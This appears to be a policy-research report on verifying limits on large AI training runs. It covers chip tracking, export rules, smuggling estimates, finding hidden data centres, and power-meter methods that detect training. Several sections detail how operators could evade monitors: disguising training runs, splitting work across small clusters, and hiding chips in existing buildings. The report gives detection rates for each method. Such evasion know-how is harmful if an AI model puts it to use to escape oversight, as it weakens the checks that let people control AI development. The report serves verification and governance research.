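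Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary management tool. Nvidia's *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* describes a program that customers install on their servers to send readings to a portal hosted by Nvidia. The program can't change how the chips work, and the customer manages the data. The version now on general release can also check cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to Nvidia's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that this check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. The software could therefore list the chips at the example site but not prove that they were genuine.

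Press accounts differ on who will use the results. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA will Einsatzorte und Cloud-Zugriffe stärker kontrollieren*, cloud companies will use the software to prove their chips' identity and location when they are audited by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership* describes Nvidia as doing the verification during BIS inspections, and adds that the company has announced no penalties for refusal. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia hasn't given a start date.

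The technology site TechCrunch, quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, objected that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory". The customer has to install the program, which a smuggler won't do. The software can help an honest operator prove that its list is right, but to find smuggled chips, somebody would have to compare the enrolled serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records and ask about chips that were sold but never enrolled. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

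### The Chip Security Act and the remote-access rule

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into American law. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be audits at the customer's site or location checks based on reply time. The requirement applies to chips that are exported or transferred, so it would seem not to cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

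The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do it, though he has nothing from them in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

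The bill had not become law by early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that the leaders of both chambers needed to attach the bill to the final annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

Even a perfect location check would miss a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this kind of remote access. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. The total includes linked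 data centers that share work.

The unit is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At peak speed, they would take more than four years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's start, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

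The BIS rule extends an inventory to cover who uses each chip. Exporters have to keep records of how the data center checks its customers and their owners, and should treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign. The rule also requires licences for many advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Malaysia plans to require data centers to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Any disagreement between the exporters' records and the Malaysian disclosures would show a verifier where to start investigating.

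### Chips outside the count

CSET says the exact volume of chips smuggled to China is unknown. Most published figures are dollar amounts from particular investigations, and they vary widely. The table converts them into H100s at about $31,000 each, the price implied by the MIRI team's 2025 estimate for 16 chips. Black-market buyers may pay more, which would mean fewer chips, and some of the money was spent on other chip models.

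| Evidence | Value | Equivalent in H100s | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments that the non-profit C4ADS traced, 2022–2025 | $13.4 million | about 430 | 19 years |
| Chips that reached China in three months, according to the *Financial Times* in 2025 | $1 billion | about 32,000 | 3 months |
| Purchases by Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation | $4.6 billion | about 147,000 | 20 days |

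Transformer cites the *Financial Times* figure, and the other two come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The Megaspeed figure covers everything the company bought, and nobody has shown how much of it, if any, went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has "counted every one" of the GPUs it deployed. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The three figures vary too widely to give a useful total, but at the middle one, three months would be long enough to supply the chips for a run at the threshold.

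The balance would show smuggled chips as missing because they appear in the manufacturer's production records, but chips made in China don't pass through an American company's books. Huawei's data center at Horinger, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents of the company's own Ascend chips, gives a minimum for what Huawei has produced. The site could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days at 40 percent utilization. The total is certainly higher, and Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its AI chip production the following year. To set an upper limit, the verifier would need the production records of the Chinese plants and their memory suppliers, which the running example's agreement does not require China to hand over.

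## Looking for chips and data centers that were not declared

Undeclared chips can break the limit only if someone runs them, which takes electricity, cooling, a building and staff. Each of these can leave evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's declaration. The search has to cover hidden data centers and, as Baker and colleagues point out, large collections of chips spread over many places.

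### What a hidden site can't do without

The table lists what a secret site with 100,000 H100s would need.

| Need | Amount | Where a verifier could find evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | About $3 billion worth | Manufacturers' sales records, customs data, procurement contracts | Resale through intermediaries |
| Electricity | About 150 MW | Grid records, power lines, substations, fuel deliveries | The other state controls the records |
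| Cooling | Enough to remove nearly all of the 150 MW as heat | Satellite images of fans and cooling towers, thermal images | Some buildings have no visible cooling equipment |
| Construction | A year or more | Satellite images of cleared land and new roofs, building permits | Existing buildings |
| Staff | Builders, technicians, AI researchers | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence agencies | Small or loyal teams |

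Construction gives the earliest warning. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports building times from just over a year to about 3.6 years for very large sites. The training run would take about 29 days, so a verifier who waits for signs of training misses the much longer construction period.

Public records are very useful in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how it compiles its public database of AI data centers, these sites normally need an air quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators who burn gas on site need a permit for that too, but it may be filed in another state. For Colossus 2 in Tennessee, xAI installed gas turbines across the border in Mississippi, as 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden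 datacenters* reports. A country that is hiding a site won't publish its permits, so a foreign verifier would depend much more on images, trade records and intelligence.

Trade records can reveal small shipments of chips. C4ADS (2026) traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. But the total is tiny compared with the 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smugglers took to China through 2025.

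### How visibility falls with size

The next table uses the earlier figure of about 1.5 kW per H100, including cooling. The costs are based on Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, which covers chips and buildings.

| H100s at the site | Power | Cost | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 GW | $45 billion | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | $4.5 billion | 29 days |
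| 10,000 | 15 MW | $450 million | 290 days |
| 5,000 | 7.5 MW | $225 million | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | $45 million | 8 years |

Few buildings other than data centers draw 150 MW, and most of those that do are heavy industrial plants, such as steelworks. Many factories draw 15 MW.

Cooling equipment also makes large sites easier to spot than small ones. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI estimates that together they can remove about 210 MW of heat, or 30 MW per tower. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about five such towers. A site with 10,000 would need only one, running at half capacity, and a single cooling tower beside a factory wouldn't look suspicious.

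Newer chips also make sites less visible because they need less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of computing equipment, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW. Epoch AI's database converts chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, so these figures don't exactly match the H100-equivalents used so far. With the 2028 mix of chips, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 44 MW before cooling, and one with 10,000 would need less than 5 MW.

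### How well open sources find large sites now

Epoch AI's analysts usually start from a lead, such as a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. When they read in the *New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, for example, they searched satellite images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by comparing them with an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when they were looking for one of Meta's sites and came across new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

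Analysts can tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and a substation. In China the substation is often inside a building, but the cables are still visible. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new buildings, but to count the fans, analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground or less. They sometimes use thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running, but a verifier would need another state's permission to fly drones over it.

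The analysts then estimate the site's power from the type, number and size of its cooling units. At the Omaha building, their estimate almost exactly matched the cooling capacity in a permit. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. This range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same data. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true power of the computing equipment. For a site whose equipment draws 130 MW, that range is 93 to 182 MW.

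The analysts can make larger errors if they misidentify the equipment. They once estimated Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Other evidence can expose such errors. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

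Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. With a world stock of 15 million H100-equivalents, even 79 percent coverage would miss over 3 million, or thirty times the example site. But coverage of the largest sites is probably better. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, the data probably include most of the sites that hold or will hold the record for size from 2024 through 2028.

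The 46 percent figure is not the chance of finding a secret site. Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest, so some of the gap is deliberate. But its analysts also benefit from company announcements and American permit records, and a state hiding a site would provide neither. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's Horinger site, so outsiders can study an AI data center in China, but Horinger is publicly known.

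Others would also need to be able to repeat a verifier's analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. If one state accused another based on a count of fans in an image, the accused state's analysts would want to check the count.

### Insiders

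People who know about an undeclared site can report it even if it is too small for satellites to pick out. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs that cover only violations of the agreement and send reports to the verifier, not the public. A report is more likely when more people know about the violation.

Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 0.1 percent chance per year of reporting it (an invented figure). The chance of at least one report within a year is then 63 percent if 1,000 people know and about 10 percent if 100 do. A smaller site is therefore harder to detect through reports from its staff, as well as through its power use, though many of the staff at any site may not know what the chips are for.

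The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but a state could choose loyal staff and threaten the rest. Inspectors can also interview several people and compare their accounts of the same building or month. Intelligence agencies don't need the other state's consent, but their evidence is harder for other governments to check. An agency may also withhold evidence that would expose an agent.

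### Estimates of how much a state could hide

The most specific recent estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to control AI development together. The group estimated with 80 percent confidence that China could divert chips amounting to between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before the deal. This estimate is from a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the group.

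In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million, which in the running example could perform 10^26 FLOP in two days at 40 percent utilization.

This estimate depends on favourable assumptions: the United States carries out its policies competently, both governments send auditors into the factories that make new chips, and they trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, says the group expects these measures to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. The running example requires much less, so a state could probably hide a larger share of its chips.

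The range also counts only what China could divert without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The United States might well have strong suspicions based on weaker evidence, and the agreement would have to specify how it could act on them.

None of these figures is the chance of finding a hidden site once it is running. A member of the team pointed out that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection". The group has said elsewhere that a project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be discovered, but it was less sure of this and gave no percentage. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and the post calls for more research on such projects.

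The essay also argues that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That is reassuring for Plan A, which tries to stop one state from overtaking the other, but not for a fixed limit of 10^26 FLOP, which the same project would pass within days.

Smuggling offers a rough comparison. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, which is about 4 percent of a 15-million stock and three times the top of the Plan A range. However, the smugglers were evading American export controls and did not have to hide the chips from Chinese inspectors. Under an agreement, China might declare those chips.

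### Existing buildings, tunnels and small clusters

A state could avoid construction, the most visible stage, by putting the chips in an existing building. A steelworks, for example, already has a large power supply. But the chips would still give off heat, and the works would still have to account for its electricity. If it stopped making steel, analysts could notice that deliveries of ore or scrap had stopped while power use stayed the same. Such signs would probably expose 100,000 chips, but 10,000 would add only 15 MW, which could be within the works' normal variation.

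AI chips are even easier to hide in ordinary data centers, which already have generators, substations and cooling. Images can't show which servers are inside. Epoch AI also says that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space. Until then, inspectors would need the right to enter data centers that the operator says contain no AI chips.

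Digging an underground site is conspicuous, but the finished site may not be. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, speculates that a military complex under construction near Beijing could hide an AI data center. He says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and that his own review of the site was preliminary and non-specialist. A 150 MW underground site would still need power lines or fuel, and some way to release its heat into air or water. A facility that a state dug years ago for another purpose would be harder to detect, because analysts would have no fresh excavation to find. If the site is military, the state also has a plausible reason to refuse entry.

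The most serious objection is that a large run could be split among small clusters. Scher and Thiergart point out that operators may do large runs in a few big data centers while such runs are legal, but that a state breaking a ban would have reason to spread the work out. They give the example of a cluster of 5,000 chips. Twenty of these would have as many chips as the 100,000-chip site, and each would draw only 7.5 MW. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers.

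Splitting gives the verifier more chances to catch the cheater, because finding any one site proves a violation. Suppose the verifier would find the single large site 90 percent of the time. If it has an independent 11 percent chance of finding each of the twenty small ones, it will find at least one about 90 percent of the time. If the chance per site is 2 percent, the total falls to 33 percent. So splitting helps the cheater only if it makes each site much harder to find, which a drop from 150 MW to 7.5 MW may well do. In practice the chances aren't independent, since one supplier's records might expose all twenty sites, and a disguise that works once may also work twenty times. The sites would also have to exchange data during the run, and the verifier could look for that traffic.

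The search for small sites also produces false alarms. Suppose a country has 5,000 industrial sites that draw between 5 and 100 MW, and analysts wrongly flag 2 percent of them (both figures are invented). The verifier would have to investigate 100 legitimate sites, perhaps to find a single undeclared data center. It could clear many of them with newer images or electricity records, but it would have to visit the rest. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and an AI agreement could adopt the same rule. States with military secrets at some of those sites would resist it.

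### How the chip count limits the search

A hidden site can't contain more chips than are unaccounted for. If comparing production with declared chips leaves 100,000 H100s missing, the verifier has to look for sites of up to 150 MW. If better records reduce the number missing to 10,000, the largest possible site draws 15 MW and needs 290 days to reach the threshold at 40 percent utilization. Fewer than about 3,200 missing chips couldn't reach it within a year, even if they all ran together at peak speed.

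Epoch AI says its methods are weak for data centers under 100 MW, which is about 67,000 H100s. That many chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in 44 days at 40 percent utilization. A site with 3,200 to 67,000 chips is therefore big enough to break the limit within a year and small enough for searches of open sources to miss. Governments have better satellites and their own agents, so they can presumably find smaller sites, but they don't publish how small.

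Most of the improvement would have to come from a more accurate chip count. A 1 percent error in a world stock of 15 million H100s is 150,000 chips, more than the example site holds. A 0.1 percent error is 15,000 chips, which would fit at a site of about 22 MW. Sales records for Nvidia's chips might eventually be that accurate. The verifier has no production records for Chinese-made chips, so in China it would have to rely most on satellite images, insiders and intelligence.

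## What power draw shows about training

After counting a site's chips, a verifier still has to test any claim that they were used only for inference. Total electricity use can't show this, because training and inference need comparable amounts of power, according to Mughees and colleagues. But a large training run makes a cluster's power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In 2026, researchers began testing whether a meter outside the operator's control can detect that rhythm.

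### Why training pulses

In a large run, each chip works on its own share of a batch, and none can start the next batch until all have exchanged results, so chips that finish early wait for the slowest. Calculating takes more power than waiting or exchanging results. The whole cluster's power draw therefore drops at the end of each batch and climbs at the start of the next. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), a paper on protecting power grids from these swings, the standard software for exchanging results makes the faster chips wait.

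*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this rhythm using published measurements of GPUs and data centers. In the model, the cycle repeats about once a second, the compute phase takes up 55 to 80 percent of it, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. At the 150 MW example site, power would swing by tens of megawatts every second.

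Other researchers describe deeper drops. Mughees and colleagues write that power can fall within seconds to the level of idle chips, 20 to 25 percent. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power of training clusters, large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second. Deeper drops are easier to detect, so a test that assumes a 30 percent drop is fairly cautious.

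Real measurements show the same pattern on a small scale. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) includes a recording of the power drawn by eight servers while they trained a language model with 70 billion weights. It followed a square wave, with regular drops across all eight. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes the exchange as a brief spike in power. A detector that looks only for repetition would work whether power drops or spikes.

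The strength of the signal also depends on d, the share of each cycle spent computing. If power alternates between two levels, the strength of the main frequency is proportional to sin(πd), so it peaks at d = 0.5 and falls to 59 percent of that peak at d = 0.8. Mixture-of-experts models can spend more than half of each cycle exchanging data, so they should be among the easier models to detect.

Inference has no such common clock. Users send requests at unpredictable times, and the software adds requests to the batch and removes them at every step. Power still jumps when the chips read a long prompt and changes more slowly over the day and week, but the variation spreads over many frequencies.

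### Following a rhythm that drifts

Looking for a peak in how strongly power varies at each frequency is a poor way to find the rhythm of a real training run, because the run's pace changes. One slow chip delays all the others, and overheating or a congested network can cut the run's speed by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. These changes spread the peak across neighbouring frequencies until it can't be distinguished from the background.

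Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, solve this with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which also look for faint tones that wander in pitch. They divide five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and measure the strength of the variation in each frame at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. They then calculate each frequency's contrast, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its strength to the frame's median strength.

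The software, a Viterbi tracker, then looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. A path gains the contrast of every frequency it passes through and loses one point for each step it moves up or down the list of frequencies. Its score is

V = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₃₆ − J) / 36

where L₁ to L₃₆ are the contrasts along the path and J is the total number of steps it moved. Suppose a run's rhythm is about seven times stronger than the median in every frame, a contrast of 2, and it drifts by ten steps in all. Its path scores (72 − 10) / 36, or about 1.7.

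Inference also has a best path, but that path has to jump between unrelated fluctuations, and the penalty for jumping keeps its score low. In one example it scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91, which was chosen so that only 1 percent of simulated sites without a large training run would exceed it.

### Results at a simulated site

Kimpson and colleagues had no power recordings from a real training site, so they generated them with Ko and Zhu's model. They added a drifting pace to the training run and wrote their own model of inference, which they deliberately made noisy. One large job used 90 percent of the site's variable power. Small training and fine-tuning runs used the rest, whether or not the large job was training. Despite this background, the tracker had to determine whether the large job was training or inference.

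It detected every run whose pace drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99 percent of those that drifted by 0.8 Hz and 96 percent of those that drifted by 1.5 Hz, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute window. These figures come from 200 simulated recordings of each kind and are within 4 percentage points of those of an approximately optimal test. A test that looked for a fixed peak detected 98 percent of runs with a steady pace but only 23 percent of those that drifted by 0.4 Hz.

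A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate per window would produce about three alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the windows from a whole day and set the false-alarm rate at 0.1 percent per day. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three alarms. Those rates depend on how well the model of inference power draw matches a real site. The researchers did not check that model against measured power, and they say a real verifier would have to set its threshold from periods when the facility was known to be free of training.

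### How fast the meter has to be

The meter must take at least two readings per second, and each reading must average over no more than half a second. If a meter averages over a full second and the training rhythm repeats once a second, each reading covers one complete cycle, so the highs and lows cancel and the readings stay flat. Detection in the simulation fell to 32 percent with one-second averaging, even when the meter reported 20 times a second, and to 33 percent with only one reading per second.

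Two readings per second are enough only because rhythms too fast for the meter to record properly show up as slower ones, which the tracker finds. A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to measure a frequency correctly, so at 2 Hz, rhythms faster than 1 Hz appear slower than they are, as when a wheel on film seems to turn backwards. Many instruments filter out fast variation to prevent this. A meter with a sharp filter of that kind would need about 3.4 readings per second, twice the highest frequency in the search.

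Utility billing meters typically record energy in blocks of 15 minutes or more, which is far too slow. But the requirement is modest for a purpose-built meter. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a meter on a rack or a building's supply could take about ten readings per second, and a verifier could clamp one around an input cable without touching the computers.

The site's own electrical equipment can still make detection harder. When it removed 90 percent or more of the variation in power draw near the middle of the search range, detection fell to between 45 and 63 percent. A verifier would therefore have to measure how that equipment changes the signal between the chips and the meter.

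### Runs that an operator tries to hide

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight types of disguise across 46 settings. The tracker detected at least 95 percent of windows at 43 of them. Of the other three, one hid 24 percent of windows but made training take 159 percent longer, and another hid 12 percent but made it take 375 percent longer. The third was more effective and did not slow the chips, so the researchers studied it and a stronger variant further.

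| Disguise | Five-minute windows missed | Runs caught within 1 hour | Within 6 hours | Within 24 hours | Extra compute to reach the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest variant | 73% | 44% | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Original version | 55% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 267% |

The false-alarm rate is 1 percent for windows and 0.1 percent per day for runs. The strongest variant hid most windows, but a day of watching still caught 87 percent of the runs. Watching for longer would not have caught all the rest, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence did not build up over time, and the test might never have raised an alarm.

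The last column shows the main drawback for the operator. The disguised models learned less from each operation, so they needed more training to become equally good. An honest run that takes 29 days at the example site would take 56 days if the disguise required 93 percent more compute, and 107 days if it required 267 percent more. When the researchers tuned the training settings separately for the honest and disguised runs, the strongest variant still needed 81 percent more compute.

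This overhead was measured on a model with 30 million weights, trained on 400 million tokens of text. By the 6 × P × D formula, that is about 7 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly a billionth of the threshold in the running example. Nobody knows whether the overhead is similar for a run a billion times larger. The researchers tested only the disguises they had thought of, and an operator with a large budget might find one with less overhead.

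### A probe on a single chip

A verifier could also take measurements much closer to the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The coil picks up the magnetic field of the current, and they sampled its signal 10 million times a second. Unlike the site-level study, this one used real measurements.

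Researchers made 930 five-second recordings of power draw. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models, each with 4 to 21 billion weights, during inference and three forms of training, as well as 25 other workloads such as sorting and matrix multiplication. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97 percent of the time on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55 percent for always guessing the most common category.

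The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the weights. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the chip's current dips briefly and varies differently than during the preceding calculations. This signal doesn't depend on a cluster's shared rhythm, so the probe could in principle identify training on one chip. The probe also doesn't need its full sampling rate, since accuracy was still 95 percent with recordings cut to about 38,000 samples per second.

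Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 more recordings, using four disguises that make training look like inference. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three but not on that one. It detected at least 99 percent of the disguised training for three of the disguises, and 48 to 88 percent for the hardest. They then added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the weights change, and detection rose to at least 98 percent. They had set the rule so that it caused no false alarms on their original inference and non-AI recordings, but it did cause some in a separate check on held-out recordings.

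The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. At those rates, the 29-day run at the example site would take between 41 and 95 days. The site-level study tested different disguises on different models, so comparing its figures with these doesn't establish which meter makes training harder to disguise.

With a probe on each of 100,000 chips, a classifier that is 97 percent accurate would give about 3,000 wrong results in every round of five-second recordings, so a verifier would have to combine many recordings before acting. The study also used only one H200, and nobody has shown that the same classifier works on other H200s, let alone on Huawei's chips.

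### Comparing the current with the declared work

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier has to learn from examples of training, and it may miss training disguised in a way nobody expected. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested an alternative that Scher and Thiergart had suggested. The verifier records the chip's supply current during the declared work and later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. This method needs no examples of training.

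Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Software learned the pattern of current during this work and flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

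In Kimpson's test, the detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip at the example site had its own probe and the same rate applied, that would be about 270,000 false alarms a day. The true rate is uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the test. That half hour of text generation produced no false alarms, but it was too short to rule out several per hour. Kimpson also didn't test the disguise that was hardest for Gargiulo and Kulp to detect.

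The method depends on the quality of the first recording. If the verifier forgets to record a type of declared work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly whenever the chip does it, so the mistake is usually obvious. If the operator trains during the recording, the monitor can classify training as normal and raise no alarm. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly run known training on the chip to check that the monitor still reacts. The recordings should also cover several days, because a monitor using a recording from one day wrongly flagged 29 percent of text generation from other days.

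An alarm from this system means only that the chip did something undeclared. The system was also in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI work, which the agreement in the running example allows. Unless the operator declared all its work in far more detail than that agreement requires, inspectors would spend much of their time on legal computation.

### Where to put the meter

A verifier could measure power at several places in a site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. It has five buildings with four halls each, and three main switchboards feed each hall. The switchboards supply smaller panels, which supply the racks. The table estimates how many meters each option would need at this site, as a rough guide to cost. The panel count assumes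 that every panel carries its full rated load.

| Position | Meters needed | Signal | Reliance on the operator | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building supply | 5 | Shared rhythm of a large run, mixed with other loads and possibly flattened by batteries | Low for the meter, but the operator controls all equipment behind it | Time per training step, length of runs |
| Main switchboard | 60 | Same rhythm, from fewer chips | Verifier needs access to the electrical rooms | Same, for each part of the site |
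| Panel or rack | About 800 panels or 2,300 racks | Same rhythm, before equipment further up can smooth it | Verifier needs access to the data halls | Same, in more detail |
| Chip | 83,000 | Separate phases of each training step | Verifier needs access to the servers, and probably a permanent presence | Model design, and possibly weights or users' text |

The operator's existing meters are a poor substitute for a verifier's own. Meta found that the power supplies in its racks consistently overstate consumption, and it corrects their readings with sensors on the panels. Chips report their own power draw through software that the operator controls, so a cheating operator could falsify those readings. A verifier's meter avoids both problems if the operator can't tamper with it.

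Grid operators could measure a site's power draw without entering it. They already collect readings from their networks, called SCADA telemetry, but usually only every few seconds. That would be too slow to follow a once-a-second rhythm, though it might show longer interruptions. Faster instruments can pick out a single site. Mughees and colleagues describe how the utility Dominion Energy traced an oscillation of about 14.7 Hz in its Virginia network to one data center campus. That oscillation was much faster than the training rhythm in Ko and Zhu's model, so the case shows that a utility can trace a disturbance to its source, but not that it can detect training.

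### What a power reading can leak

Most AI companies could probably accept a power meter on the building supply. It would show when a large run started and stopped and how long each step took. A rival might learn something from the step time, which depends on the model size, the batch size, the chips and the links between them. But the readings would contain little detail, because each one combines the power of thousands of chips and the meter takes only several a second.

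A probe on a single chip puts the operator's secrets at greater risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers recovered the structure of neural networks, and even their weights, from physical signals. Other attackers reconstructed users' text by working out which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active. Not all of these attacks used the power supply, and none shows that the H200 probe would leak the same secrets, but operators would have reason to object to the probe.

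A high-speed recording could therefore give the verifier information about the weights, even though the verifier never copies a file. Recording less could reduce this risk. The classifier's accuracy at 38,000 samples per second suggests that a verifier could discard more than 99 percent of the samples, though nobody has tested whether the remaining ones still leak secrets. Running the classifier in a sealed device next to the chip could also reduce the risk, if the device reports only "training", "inference" or "other".

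### False alarms and hidden rhythms

A site-level detector identifies training by the rhythm of its power draw, but other loads can have the same rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that produce no trained model, including inference with regular bursts of requests, a non-AI program that repeats a similar cycle, and a chip's own power controller. Three classifiers labelled at least 97 percent of each load's recordings as training. Faster sampling wouldn't distinguish all five from training, because one load did every step of training and then discarded the result.

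Some of these loads are likely to occur at honest sites. Measurements of a real A100 showed a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz in its power draw, caused by its power controller. This should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers don't act in unison. Their combined signal grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips, while the signal from synchronized training grows in proportion to the number. With 100,000 chips, the controllers' rhythm would be about 300 times weaker relative to training than on a single chip. Inference is a harder problem, since a company that processes a large batch of documents overnight may run its chips in regular steps. The verifier could list each site's known rhythms and ignore them, but it would then miss training at those frequencies.

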